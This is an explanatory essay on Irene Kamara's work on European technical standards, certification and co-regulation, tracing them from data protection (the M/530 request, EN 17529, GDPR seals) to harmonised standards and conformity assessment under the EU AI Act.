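# Irene Kamara on technical standards, certification and co-regulation, from data protection to the EU AI Act

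## Technical standards, certification and co-regulation: the basic ideas

Irene Kamara, a legal scholar at the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT) in the Netherlands, studies technical standards and certification in European Union law. Many EU laws state general aims, leave the technical detail to standards written by private bodies, and rely on other bodies to certify compliance with those standards. Kamara first examined this arrangement in data protection and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Act now relies on it too.

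Tilburg University lists Kamara as Associate Professor and dates her doctorate, a joint track with the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, to June 2021. Her thesis and her book *Standardizing Personal Data Protection* (Oxford University Press, 2025) both deal with standards and the right to protection of personal data. Before her academic career she practised law in Athens. According to Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, she also did a traineeship at CEN and CENELEC, two of the three private bodies that write European standards. *Harmonised Standards & Empirically Informed Regulation* (Kamara, 2025), her slides for a talk that November, lists a seat from 2020 to 2024 on the cybersecurity and privacy committee of NEN, the Dutch national standards body. She has also written studies for the European Commission's justice department and for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. She therefore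 knows the standards committees at first hand, and although she criticises the system, she would probably rather repair it than scrap it.

### Standards, and the checks made against them

Toy safety law requires a wooden rattle sold in the EU to be safe for a small child, but gives little detail on how hard a tester should pull on the handle to see whether it comes off. A technical standard supplies that detail. Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2012), which organises European standardisation, defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated or continuous application, and "with which compliance is not compulsory". A technical specification is a document that prescribes requirements for a product, process, service or system, which can cover dimensions, performance, labelling and test methods.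 For toys, CEN and CENELEC direct parents to the EN 71 series in *European Standards*.

The prefix EN marks a European standard, meaning one that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI has adopted. EU law recognises these three as the European standardisation organisations. A harmonised standard is a European standard that one of them wrote at the Commission's request to help apply EU harmonisation legislation (laws that set common requirements across the member states, such as toy safety law). Its text need not look different from that of other European standards.

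Conformity assessment means checking whether the rattle meets the requirements, and either the maker or an outside body can do it. When an outside body confirms in writing that the rattle meets them, the company has a certification. Accreditation is an official finding that a testing or certification body is competent to do its work, which gives buyers and regulators a reason to trust it. A notified body is an outside assessor that a member state has designated to carry out the assessments that EU product law requires. It is called "notified" because the state must notify the Commission of its choice.

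The link between harmonised standards and conformity assessment matters for Kamara's writing on voluntariness. Under the EU's 2009 toy safety directive, a maker that has followed harmonised standards covering all the relevant safety requirements may do the assessment itself. A maker that has chosen another route, or for whose toy no such standards exist, must have a notified body examine a model of the toy. Following the standards is voluntary, but a maker that chooses not to must pay for this extra examination.

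### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

Regulation 1025/2012 sets out how a harmonised standard comes about, and the power to decide changes hands several times on the way.

The Commission starts the process by publishing a yearly programme of the standards it intends to request, though it can skip this step in urgent cases. It then drafts a standardisation request, which sets a deadline and the requirements that the requested document must meet. It must first consult the standardisation organisations, the stakeholder groups that receive EU funding, and specialists in the sector. A committee of member state representatives votes on the draft and can block it. If the draft passes, the Commission adopts the request as a formal decision.

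The organisations have one month to accept or refuse the request. According to Kamara's slides, acceptance creates a binding obligation. Since a 2022 amendment, only the representatives of national standardisation bodies, such as NEN, may make this decision within each organisation. The same restriction applies to accepting new work items under the request and to adopting, revising or withdrawing the resulting standards.

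Drafting then passes to a technical committee of experts, which works by consensus. At CEN and CENELEC, the national members suspend their own work on the same subject, and "mirror committees" of interested parties in each country decide what that country will contribute. Kamara's Dutch seat was at this national level. The Commission may attend the technical committee as an observer, alongside organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment, but Kamara stresses in her slides that it "does NOT vote". The experts write the draft, though the Commission can tell them if it falls short of the law.

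A finished draft goes out for public enquiry, where anyone interested may comment and the national members cast a weighted vote. If they approve it unanimously, the standard goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee reworks the text and the members vote again. According to CEN's *Formal Vote*, they have four weeks to do so and must give reasons for every negative vote. Three societal organisations (ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and ETUC for trade unions) may submit an opinion at this stage but have no vote. A draft harmonised standard should in principle already have been assessed by consultants, who check it against the legal requirements and the Commission's request, as Austrian Standards explains in *European Standards (EN standards)*.

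To comply with the 2022 amendment, CEN's *Voting policy* provides for votes on requested standards to be counted twice, once for all national members and once for a narrower group that CEN calls "Blue-type" members. If the full membership approves a draft but the Blue-type members reject it, it goes back for discussion, and if there is still no agreement, the Blue-type members decide. The amendment reserves these decisions to national standardisation bodies, which the Regulation defines as bodies that a member state has notified to the Commission. Because CEN also has members from outside the EU, the double count ensures that the notified bodies make the final decision.

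After a standard is adopted, the Commission and the standardisation organisation together assess whether it matches the original request. If it does, and it also satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission must publish a reference to it in the Official Journal of the European Union without delay. Only the reference appears there; the text stays under copyright, and readers ordinarily pay for it. A member state or the European Parliament may object that the standard does not fully meet the legal requirements, and the Commission then decides whether to publish, restrict or withdraw the reference.

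Once a harmonised standard is cited in the Official Journal, products that conform to it gain a presumption of conformity, the main legal benefit of using the standard. Each product law sets out this presumption. Kamara's example is the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 statute on the security of connected products, under which a product that conforms to cited standards, or to parts of them, is presumed to meet the essential requirements "covered by those standards". The presumption extends only to those requirements, so a rattle that passes a standard on detachable parts is not presumed to be free of toxic paint. An authority can still show that the rattle is dangerous, but it has to make that case, whereas without the presumption the maker would have had to demonstrate that the rattle was safe.

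All this may soon change. The Commission proposed new rules on standard-setting on 6 October 2026, according to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026). *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, notes that the proposal would repeal the 2012 Regulation. Parliament and the Council have yet to decide on the proposal, so the procedure above still applies.

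### Kamara's classification: self-regulation or co-regulation

In *Co-regulation in EU personal data protection*, Kamara (2017) draws a distinction to help lawyers classify rules that private experts write and nobody has to follow, but that still determine who carries the burden of proof. She uses this distinction throughout her later work.

She takes her definition of self-regulation from the legal scholar Julia Black: a group of persons or bodies, acting together, regulates itself and others who accept its authority. An ordinary European standard fits. If a CEN committee writes a standard on air quality, the committee's members may use it, but so may any company that took no part in the drafting. By complying, that company indirectly acknowledges the standardisation body's capacity to make rules. Kamara therefore calls such standards *collective* self-regulation, as opposed to the individual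 kind, in which a single firm binds only itself. She rests the label on two features, that compliance is voluntary and that the market usually drives the work. She also concedes that "voluntary" describes only the decision to adopt a standard. A firm that claims compliance takes on obligations, and people may come to treat the standard as official. (Court rulings have since strained the word further.)

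Kamara classifies a standard written at the Commission's request as co-regulation, in which the legislator sets the aims, private parties work out the measures, and public authorities supervise. She finds this supervision at several stages: the Commission describes the policy goals and the type of document it wants, approves the technical committee's work plan before drafting begins, and may attend the meetings. The standardisation organisations still decide the content independently. Her test case was a 2015 request for standards on privacy by design, which was still in progress when she wrote.

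The classification fits the Regulation well, perhaps better than Kamara's own list suggests. Observer status and a work plan are fairly weak instruments. The stronger ones come at the end, when the Commission checks the finished standard and can decline to cite it. But a refusal may come after years of committee work, and the Commission cannot simply rewrite the text itself. Ordinary European standards are also a little less private than "self-regulation" implies, because the Regulation obliges the standards organisations to publish their work programmes and encourage participation by consumers and small firms, whether or not the Commission asked for the standard. The two categories are better understood as ranges on a scale of public involvement, and Kamara herself writes that oversight in co-regulation exists "in varying degrees".

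### Why she wanted co-regulation, and what she conceded

Her main argument starts from technology neutrality, the principle that a law should apply equally whatever technique people use. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's central data protection statute, follows this principle, yet it also requires organisations to build data protection into their systems, without specifying how. Kamara shows why a legislator should hesitate to specify this in the statute. If a statute on networks of connected household devices endorses a particular anonymisation technique and researchers later learn to defeat it, companies can obey the law while exposing the people it was meant to protect, until the legislator amends it. A statute that bans a weak technique becomes just as outdated if engineers later fix the weakness. She therefore proposes putting the technical detail in standards,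 which can be specific to a technology without tying the law to it. This is the most durable of her reasons, because it depends on the nature of statutes and hardly at all on how well any committee performs.

Her claim that standards develop faster than legislation, which "in principle" lets them keep up with technology, has held up less well. The Commission now puts the average time to develop a standard at six years and hopes that its proposal will cut this to four, according to EUbusiness in *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The GDPR took four years from proposal to publication, between 2012 and 2016. The European Commission (2025) has also identified standard-setting delays as one of the key barriers in the single market. This evidence counts against her claim for a first standard in a new field, but the claim partly holds for revisions. CEN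 and CENELEC review every European standard within five years of publication, and a committee can update a test method without reopening a statute in Parliament.

The remaining, practical reason is that national supervisory authorities, which enforce the law, often lack the staff to monitor the growing number of organisations that process personal data. If a company follows a recognised standard, an auditor can use it as a first point of reference. Kamara makes this conditional on the standard itself being in line with the law. A supervisor who relies on a defective standard would miss violations that the standard allows.

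She acknowledges that industry-led rules may fail to protect individuals and small firms, and cites the political scientists Colin Bennett and Charles Raab, who found that self-regulation tends to be more lenient than government requirements. She also cites the legal scholar Dennis Hirsch, who objects on behalf of business that pure self-regulation cannot guarantee that a company which follows the rules has complied with the law, so too few companies join. Where a harmonised standard exists, the presumption of conformity answers this objection by giving companies some of the legal assurance that self-regulation alone cannot.

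The worry about lenient rules is harder to answer. Kamara writes that flexible, market-driven procedures may produce results that favour the groups taking part. She proposes public oversight that protects the standard's purpose while leaving the standards organisation independent, but she does not explain in the article how an authority should do both when the two conflict. She also warns that standards are not law and cannot replace it, that each has a limited scope, and that an organisation cannot fully comply with data protection law through standards alone.

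There are still complaints about participation in standardisation. The October 2026 proposal would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to secure effective representation for small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, three organisations representing small businesses welcomed the proposal's aims and called for stronger representation of small firms.

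## Standards and certificates in data protection law

In January 2015 the European Commission asked CEN, CENELEC and ETSI to write standards on privacy for security technologies such as surveillance cameras and biometric door locks (request M/530). Kamara used this request as her test case for co-regulation in 2017. She had to judge it without its results, which now exist.

### The 2015 request on privacy by design

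As Kamara explains, the Commission wanted one or more European standards on how manufacturers and service providers should manage privacy when designing, developing and producing security technologies. It also wanted companion documents on how to apply them, with descriptions of roles and tasks, hardware and software requirements, and templates. The standards organisations could decide how many documents to write.

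Kamara correctly calls M/530 the first request to rest on Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects personal data. However, the Commission had made an earlier request on data protection in 1999, before the Charter existed. *Guidance and gaps analysis for European standardisation* (Quemard, Schallabök and colleagues, 2018), a report for ENISA to which Kamara contributed, lists this request, titled *Mandate addressed to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI*. The Commission did not order any particular standard, but invited the three organisations to work out how standards could support the 1995 Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor, and to report within nine months.

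Privacy by design means building safeguards into a system from the start. Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, illustrates the need for it with a Finnish case. A public hospital kept patient records in a system that did not fully log who opened them. A patient with HIV suspected that people without authorisation had read her file, but the hospital could not reliably check. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Finland had violated her right to private life. Finnish law already offered compensation for leaks, but the court wanted practical protection that would prevent unauthorised access.

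Article 25 of the GDPR now imposes a general duty of this kind, under the name "data protection by design and by default". The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. (A processor, such as a payroll bureau, handles the data on a controller's behalf.)

Kamara criticises the Commission for writing "privacy by design" and using privacy and data protection almost interchangeably, although the Charter protects them as separate rights. A list of office telephone extensions, for example, is personal data, but few people would call it private. Only data protection by design is a legal obligation, so a committee that took the Commission's wording literally could have written a good standard that did not address that obligation.

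She also criticises the request's timing. The Commission issued it a year before the EU adopted the GDPR, and based it mainly on the Directive that the GDPR was about to replace. Its references to the new law are to the 2012 proposal, whose articles had different numbers. Kamara expected the drafters to work from the new law anyway, but thought the request's wording would confuse them.

She goes further in objecting to the subject itself, arguing that it was too early to standardise privacy by design because nobody had yet settled what it meant in practice. Bygrave's reading of Article 25 supports her, since he finds both the limits of the duty and the methods for meeting it unclear. Quemard and colleagues still found the concept poorly explained in standards work in 2018, but Kamara was among the contributors, so this is hardly independent confirmation. Her objection is also in tension with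 her own case for standards, which is that the law is abstract and somebody has to make it concrete. A concept that everyone already understood would need a standard much less. Her objection is stronger as a point about sequence, because a committee can write down a practice that engineers have tried, but if it also has to invent the practice, the result may be vague.

Finally, the request addresses manufacturers, but the GDPR does not bind them because they process no personal data. A shop that installs cameras is the controller and must answer for data protection by design, but only the manufacturer can redesign the cameras. Kamara calls this a paradox, and treats it more as a reason for having the standard than as a fault in the request. Manufacturers could use the standard to show customers that a product respects the law. The Commission could appeal only to a responsibility "from a societal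 and ethical point of view". Bygrave likewise faults Article 25 for not directly addressing the engineers who build information systems. Even the European Parliament's draft, the broadest of the three, extended the duty only as far as processors. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to follow the standard only if their customers ask for it.

### What came of the request

CEN, CENELEC and ETSI set up a joint working group in 2015, but ETSI left and prepared its own documents, including a practical guide to privacy and a specification on encryption. Quemard and colleagues cite the split as evidence that standards bodies have trouble agreeing on what to standardise and in what order.

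CEN approved the main standard, EN 17529, in December 2021 and published it in May 2022, more than seven years after the request. CEN-CENELEC's *Discover new EN 17529 on data protection and privacy by design* (2022) presents it as an example of European standards that complement international ones by addressing European values. Two technical reports accompany it, one on video surveillance and one on biometric access control. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue page *M/530*, they are 15 and 12 pages long and contain only recommendations.

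Under the standard, a manufacturer first breaks its product or service down into categories to see which requirements apply, according to the contents list and foreword in iTeh Standards' *Data protection and privacy by design and by default* (2022). Some requirements concern how the company develops products, and others concern what the product must be able to do, such as erase data, limit how much it collects, or export data in a portable form. The manufacturer then determines its "level of achievement" and issues its own declaration.

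Two of Kamara's criticisms became much weaker as the standard was drafted. Its title now names data protection as well as privacy, and the work took so long that the committee could write for the finished GDPR. An annex relates the standard to Article 25. The committee also extended the standard from the security industry to all sectors, which makes it more widely useful but probably less specific about any one product.

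EN 17529 carries no presumption of conformity, because no clause in the GDPR attaches one to standards. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Data protection and privacy by design and by default* (2022), accordingly lists "None" under directives or regulations. A camera maker that follows the 62-page standard can use this to sell the camera, and the shop that buys it has some evidence to show an inspector, but the inspector does not have to presume compliance. Dennis Hirsch's objection to self-regulation, that companies will not join if joining cannot guarantee compliance, therefore applies here even though the Commission ordered the standard.

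The committee began revising the standard's 2022 edition on 27 April 2026, according to *Data protection and privacy by design and by default*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. One aim is to ensure that the text accurately reflects all relevant GDPR requirements, which suggests that the committee sees gaps in the 2022 edition. Another is to provide the basis for a GDPR certification scheme.

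### Three uses for standards, and a limit

In her 2021 dissertation, *Data Protection Standardisation*, Kamara looks beyond M/530 to what standards can do for data protection law in general. She notes that they can inform a law before legislators write it, as with the reform of the EU's ePrivacy rules on electronic communications. Most of her analysis concerns their uses once a law exists, which she sorts by whom the standard is for.

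Some standards help organisations comply with the GDPR, which requires measures "appropriate" to the risk. A hospital, for example, needs stronger measures than a bakery with a customer list. A standard can specify which measures suit which risk. Kamara distinguishes cases where such a standard is merely useful from cases where the legal duty can hardly work without one. Cases of the second kind usually have a strong technical component, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes and keeping the key elsewhere).

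Other standards serve the people whose data organisations process. Kamara's 2017 article gives the example of Do Not Track, a specification then in development at the World Wide Web Consortium. A user sets a preference once, and the browser sends it to every website the user visits. The GDPR seems to give it a legal basis, since it expressly allows people to object to processing "by automated means using technical specifications", but a voluntary specification does not oblige websites to act on the signal. Kamara concludes that, without technical or legal enforcement, such a standard can communicate people's wishes but cannot guarantee that anyone will respect them. This seriously weakens the case for voluntary standards, because those who decide whether to adopt a standard are often those whose conduct the user wants to restrain.

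Kamara calls the remaining group "meta-rules", meaning standards for the bodies that administer the law. If each certification body and national authority works in its own way, the public will face many seals that they don't recognise and learn nothing from. Common standards for issuing certificates can reduce this fragmentation.

All of these uses are limited by the scope of standards. Standards deal with products, services, systems and management processes, whereas data protection law regulates processing operations, meaning what an organisation does with personal data. Kamara concludes that standards may reach only "peripheral components" of such an operation. A standard for the shop's camera can require that the owner be able to delete footage after three days. But whether the shop may film its staff room at all depends on its purpose and on the alternatives, which a requirement for cameras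 cannot settle. "Peripheral" may understate the importance of the technical part, since the Finnish hospital's failure lay in a missing software function. Still, even a perfectly designed product can serve an unlawful purpose, which is the main reason conformity with a product standard cannot substitute for compliance with the GDPR.

Her dissertation also raises procedural objections, including that voluntary standards may become compulsory in practice. These objections apply to standardisation generally and are relevant to whether the EU should delegate such choices at all.

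### How GDPR certification works

Certification under Articles 42 and 43 of the GDPR avoids the mismatch of scope because it applies to the processing operation itself. It also gives public authorities more say over the content of the rules than M/530 did.

A scheme owner, often a private company, writes the criteria. A national supervisory authority must approve them, after an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together. Alternatively, the EDPB can approve the criteria itself, which lets the scheme award a European Data Protection Seal, valid across the EU.

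A certification body needs accreditation, which lasts at most five years. Member states may assign the task of accrediting to the supervisory authority, the national accreditation body, or both. A national accreditation body must apply the international standard ISO/IEC 17065, together with extra requirements from the supervisory authority. The GDPR itself names this standard, which is a good example of Kamara's meta-rules.

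A company that wants a certificate gives the certification body access to the relevant processing and the necessary information. Before issuing a certificate, the certification body must inform the supervisory authority, which can order it not to issue the certificate. A certificate lasts at most three years, but the company can renew it. The certification body must withdraw it if the company stops meeting the criteria. Supervisory authorities may also issue certificates.

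*Governing the shadow of hierarchy*, an article on codes and certificates in data protection, calls the arrangement "enhanced self-regulation", in which private bodies interpret, monitor and sometimes enforce the rules. Kamara's term "co-regulation" seems to fit better. Under M/530, the standards organisations decided the content of the standard, whereas a data protection authority must approve certification criteria before anyone can use them, and can still block an individual certificate.

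Despite this public control, a certificate does not reduce the responsibility of the controller or processor under Article 42, and the authorities keep all their powers. Under Article 25, a company may use a certificate only as "an element" in demonstrating compliance. The GDPR does not create a presumption of conformity for certified processing, so an authority that finds a violation can act on it without first disproving the certificate. The authority must take the certificate into account when it decides on a fine, which is a modest benefit to the company.

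This caution is justified because a certificate records what an assessor found at a particular time, while processing changes whenever a company buys new software or finds a new use for its customer data. If a certificate created a presumption of compliance, the authority would have to argue against a finding that might be two years old. Without that presumption, however, companies pay for an audit and receive little legal certainty in return.

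### The software maker that processes no data

Suppose a company sells payroll software that employers install on their own computers. Because the company never receives the employees' data, it is neither a controller nor a processor and has no processing operation to submit for certification. An employer that uses the software can apply for a certificate covering its payroll processing, and the assessor may then examine the software as one component. If the company begins to host the same software for its customers, it becomes a processor and can apply for a certificate for the hosting.

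Official descriptions can make it unclear whether certification applies to products or to processing operations. In *Certification*, the French authority CNIL describes a way of establishing that "a product, service, process, or data system" meets approved criteria. In an opinion on the Europrivacy scheme, the EDPB (2026) notes that certification can help people assess the data protection of "relevant products and services", but it defines the purpose of certification as demonstrating the compliance of "processing operations by controllers and processors", which is the wording of Article 42.

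The restriction makes some sense, because software that can delete old payslips protects nobody if the employer never turns the function on. But the restriction leaves Kamara's paradox about manufacturers unresolved and complicates the revision of EN 17529. The 2022 edition applies to product development "before (or independently of) any specific application integration", when there is usually no processing to certify. If the committee wants a GDPR certification scheme, it will have to add requirements for controllers or processors, or let them rely on a conforming product when they apply for certification themselves.

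The software maker has better prospects under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which allows information technology products, services and processes to be certified. The payroll package itself can qualify if a scheme covers it. ENISA prepares each scheme and the Commission adopts it for the whole EU, whereas many GDPR schemes rest on one national authority's approval. A cybersecurity scheme can offer different levels of assurance and let makers assess simple products themselves. Most importantly, another EU law can attach a presumption of conformity to the certificate, as the Cyber Resilience Act does.

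A cybersecurity certificate covers only part of what data protection law requires. A well-secured payroll system may still contain health data that the employer had no right to collect. Kamara (2017) warned the standards bodies that "data protection is not only about data security" in her workshop slides, *Interplay between standardisation and the General Data Protection Regulation*. Quemard, Kamara and their colleagues nevertheless recommended building privacy standards into the cybersecurity certification framework. This is a sensible way to reach manufacturers, provided that buyers understand that a certificate for a product's features does not cover how they use the product.

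### The study for the Commission, and take-up by 2026

TILT led a ten-month study of certification for the Commission's justice department, starting in August 2017, before the GDPR took effect. It surveyed standards bodies and industry. According to Kamara's slides, one aim was to advise the Commission on Article 43(9), which lets it set technical standards for certification mechanisms and seals.

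The resulting study, published in 2019 as *Data Protection Certification Mechanisms*, found that the take-up of standards and certificates depends on economic considerations, quality, endorsement by authorities, and trust or reputation. It discusses promoting certification through common technical standards, information and training, and possible penalties. It also covers transfers of data to companies outside the EU, which can use a GDPR certificate to show that they have suitable safeguards. The Cross-Border Privacy Rules of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), an existing certification system for such transfers, offered the EU a good model for organising oversight, but their criteria and means of redress did not fully match the GDPR's conditions, so the EU could not simply accept APEC certificates.

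In a July 2019 communication, available as EU Monitor's *Data protection rules as a trust-enabler in the EU and beyond* (2019), the Commission promised to monitor the development of certification schemes and to use its powers "if appropriate". It also raised the possibility of a new standardisation request. The current revision of EN 17529 still relies on the 2015 request.

Certification schemes were slow to appear. The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, and the EDPB approved Europrivacy as a European seal only in October 2022. The European Centre for Certification and Privacy, which owns the scheme, announced in *The GDPR European Data Protection Seal Approved by the EU* (2022) that authorities would take Europrivacy certificates into account "in case of litigation". This is true but incomplete, and a company could easily read more protection into the phrase than Article 42 gives.

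The EDPB's public register, *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, had 17 entries in August 2026, up from 15 in June. There are fewer separate schemes than entries because some schemes appear twice. Europrivacy has one entry for organisations subject to the GDPR and another for companies outside the European Economic Area that import data from it. EuroPriSe, a German scheme for processors, is listed both with national criteria and as a European seal. Some schemes leave out certain kinds of processing. For example, the EDPB records that the one owned by Luxembourg's data protection authority excludes processing that specifically targets children under 16.

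All ten entries on the register's first page are for controllers or processors. One is a catalogue from the German certifier TÜV NORD for inspecting an "IT solution". The payroll software maker might wrongly conclude from that title that it could get its product certified.

Seventeen entries after eight years is modest, though the recent growth suggests that the system is no longer stalled. The register lists schemes, not the companies certified under them, so it doesn't show how popular certification has become. It does help narrow down the study's four factors, because every scheme on it already has an authority's endorsement. If companies still hesitate, the likelier reasons are the cost of the audit and how little legal protection certification provides.

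## Harmonised standards and conformity assessment under the AI Act

GDPR certification is voluntary, and a company that never seeks it loses little. Under the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), the provider of a high-risk AI system must complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. A provider that follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal also gains a presumption of conformity, which the GDPR does not provide.

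Kamara's chapter *Standards, certificates, registration* (2026), written for Hart Publishing's commentary on the Act, covers Articles 40 and 41, on standards and common specifications, and Articles 44 to 49, on certificates, declarations, marking and registration. The chapter's title leaves out Article 43, which lays down the assessment procedures and is where a missing standard has its largest effect.

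### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product that EU law already regulates, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. Annex I to the Act lists the relevant product laws. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

A system can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the annex's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Software that only does a narrow procedural task in one of these areas, such as converting CVs into a single format, can be exempt if it poses no significant risk. The provider must then document its reasons and register the software. Software that profiles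 people in these areas is always high-risk, including tools that score job applicants.

Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets the requirements for high-risk AI systems. The provider must manage the system's risks, train it on suitable data, document it, make it keep logs, explain it to users, allow for human oversight, and make it accurate, robust and secure. Section 3 places duties on companies, including running a quality management system under Article 17. Many of these requirements are abstract. For example, training data must be "sufficiently representative", but the Act does not specify how many applicants over fifty should be included in the training data for a CV-screening tool.

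### The presumption, and what the Commission can do without a standard

Under Article 40, a high-risk system that conforms to a cited harmonised standard is presumed to meet the Section 2 requirements, as far as the standard covers them. Each cited standard has an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Article 40 also offers a presumption of conformity to developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, if they follow harmonised standards. But the Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026, according to *AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing on the Act's timetable. Developers can follow a code of practice, but it does not give them this presumption.

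If suitable standards are lacking, Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications itself, and these also carry a presumption of conformity. It may do so only if it has already requested a standard and the standards organisations refused the request, missed the deadline, or produced a standard that does not comply with the request or does not sufficiently address fundamental rights. The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a suitable standard, with none expected within a reasonable period. The Commission must consult an advisory forum of stakeholders and put its draft to a committee of member states.

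CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadlines for the AI standards, so the Commission could already cite the delay as a ground for adopting common specifications. The condition that no standard is expected within a reasonable period is harder to meet, because the committee is still drafting and the Commission can always expect a standard next year. Common specifications would also be less voluntary than standards, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. In Kamara's terms, they would no longer be co-regulation, since a public authority would decide their content. The Brussels Times reported that the October 2026 proposal on standardisation would clarify when the Commission may adopt common specifications and allow interim outputs to support conformity.

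### A CV-screening tool

Under Article 43, a company that sells employers software for reading CVs and ranking applicants must assess the software by "internal control". The company checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the Section 2 requirements. It then confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match the documentation. No outside body takes part, whether or not harmonised standards exist.

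A missing standard therefore leaves the procedure unchanged, but it weakens the company's legal position. Without a cited standard on data, the company has to choose its own test of whether the training data represents women, older applicants and people with foreign degrees well enough, and defend that choice if an authority questions it. If it could follow the method in a cited standard, the authority would have to show that the software still fell short.

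A weak standard could be worse for applicants than no standard, because a company could assess its own software against an easy test and gain the presumption of conformity. Nobody outside the company has to examine CV-screening software before employers use it. The Act's preamble justifies this internal control on the grounds that certifiers' experience is mainly in product safety, and presents the limited role of outside assessment as suitable for an initial phase. The Commission can later extend notified-body assessment to CV-screening software.

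### A face recognition system

Another company sells a stadium a remote biometric identification system that compares spectators' faces with photographs of banned fans. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, confirms that biometrics is currently the only Annex III area in which notified bodies have a role.

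The company may choose between internal control and a notified body only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications to show that the system meets Section 2. It must use a notified body if neither exists or if it has applied a standard only in part. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the company must use a notified body only for the restricted part.

Suppose the Commission has cited standards for every requirement except robustness. Article 43 does not specify how the stadium system must then be assessed. The parallel rule for regulated products is clearer because it requires standards "covering all requirements set out in Section 2". The same strict reading makes sense for biometrics, since a company could otherwise avoid outside assessment by following one standard on logging. Under that reading, a notified body would have to assess the whole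 system if even one standard were missing.

The notified body audits the company's quality management and examines the technical documentation. It can demand access to the training and test data, require further tests or run its own. If other means fail, it can inspect the trained model, including its parameters. When police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority does this work in place of a private body. The 2026 amendment makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for the outside assessment of some systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and the Office must entrust that assessment to notified bodies.

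Delay therefore has opposite effects in the two cases. While standards are missing, the CV company assesses itself with less guidance, but the face recognition company must be assessed by a notified body. Once the standards are complete, the face recognition company can assess itself too. A spectator might reasonably prefer the current requirement for outside assessment, provided the notified body knows how to test face recognition without an agreed method. That is a large proviso, because the missing standards would have specified what to measure.

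Some product makers face a similar choice. Suppose a ride-on toy car uses AI to brake before obstacles and counts as high-risk. Under the amended Article 43, its maker can still choose self-assessment only if it has followed the toy safety standards and, for all the AI requirements, standards or common specifications.

### Certificates, declarations, marking and registration

If a notified body finds that a system meets the requirements, it issues a certificate. The certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for a product under Annex I, and the body can renew it after a reassessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the fault in time. Notified bodies must also tell the authorities which certificates they grant, refuse or withdraw.

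The CV company has no such certificate. Like every provider of a high-risk system, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for meeting the requirements, and keeps the declaration for ten years. It then applies the CE marking, in digital form if it supplies the software digitally. The marking looks the same on both systems, except that a notified body's number follows it when one has taken part in the assessment. On a CV tool, the marking does not mean that an outside body has approved the system.

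Before sale, the provider registers itself and the system in an EU database. Public authorities that use Annex III systems must register their use too. Biometric systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a closed section of the database, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers, so the public cannot see everything.

A provider must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system. Changes that a learning system makes after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned for them in the original assessment. Article 46 allows an authority to let a system onto the market temporarily without a completed assessment for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life.

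### One standard cited, the rest unfinished

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, their joint committee on AI, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. In May 2023 the Commission requested standards, with a deadline of April 2025. The request was based on the 2021 proposal because the final Act did not yet exist. Kamara had found a similar fault in the Commission's 2015 request for privacy standards, which came before the GDPR.

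The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request on 23 June 2025 with one adapted to the final Act. The new request kept the same ten topics: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC had reported "significant delays" in September 2024, yet the Commission gave them only about ten weeks, until 31 August 2025, and they missed that deadline too.

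The task was also harder than ordinary product standardisation. The Commission asked for methods of testing and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, and wanted the standards to help minimise risks to fundamental rights. A committee can specify how hard to pull a rattle's handle in a test, but agreeing on a measurement that shows whether software treats job applicants fairly is much harder. JTC 21 also could not simply copy international standards. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, helps a company set up an AI management system, but the European Commission finds that the standard's goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires.

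JTC 21 therefore wrote its own quality management standard, EN 18286. The draft went out for comment in autumn 2025, and on 30 October CEN and CENELEC announced measures to speed up its publication, according to Prickett's *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates their adoption of the standard to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

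According to the European Parliament briefing, the other standards were still in development in late October. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may soon have to extend or replace it. The Commission must also respond to the European Ombudsman's call for more openness about the drafting, made in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

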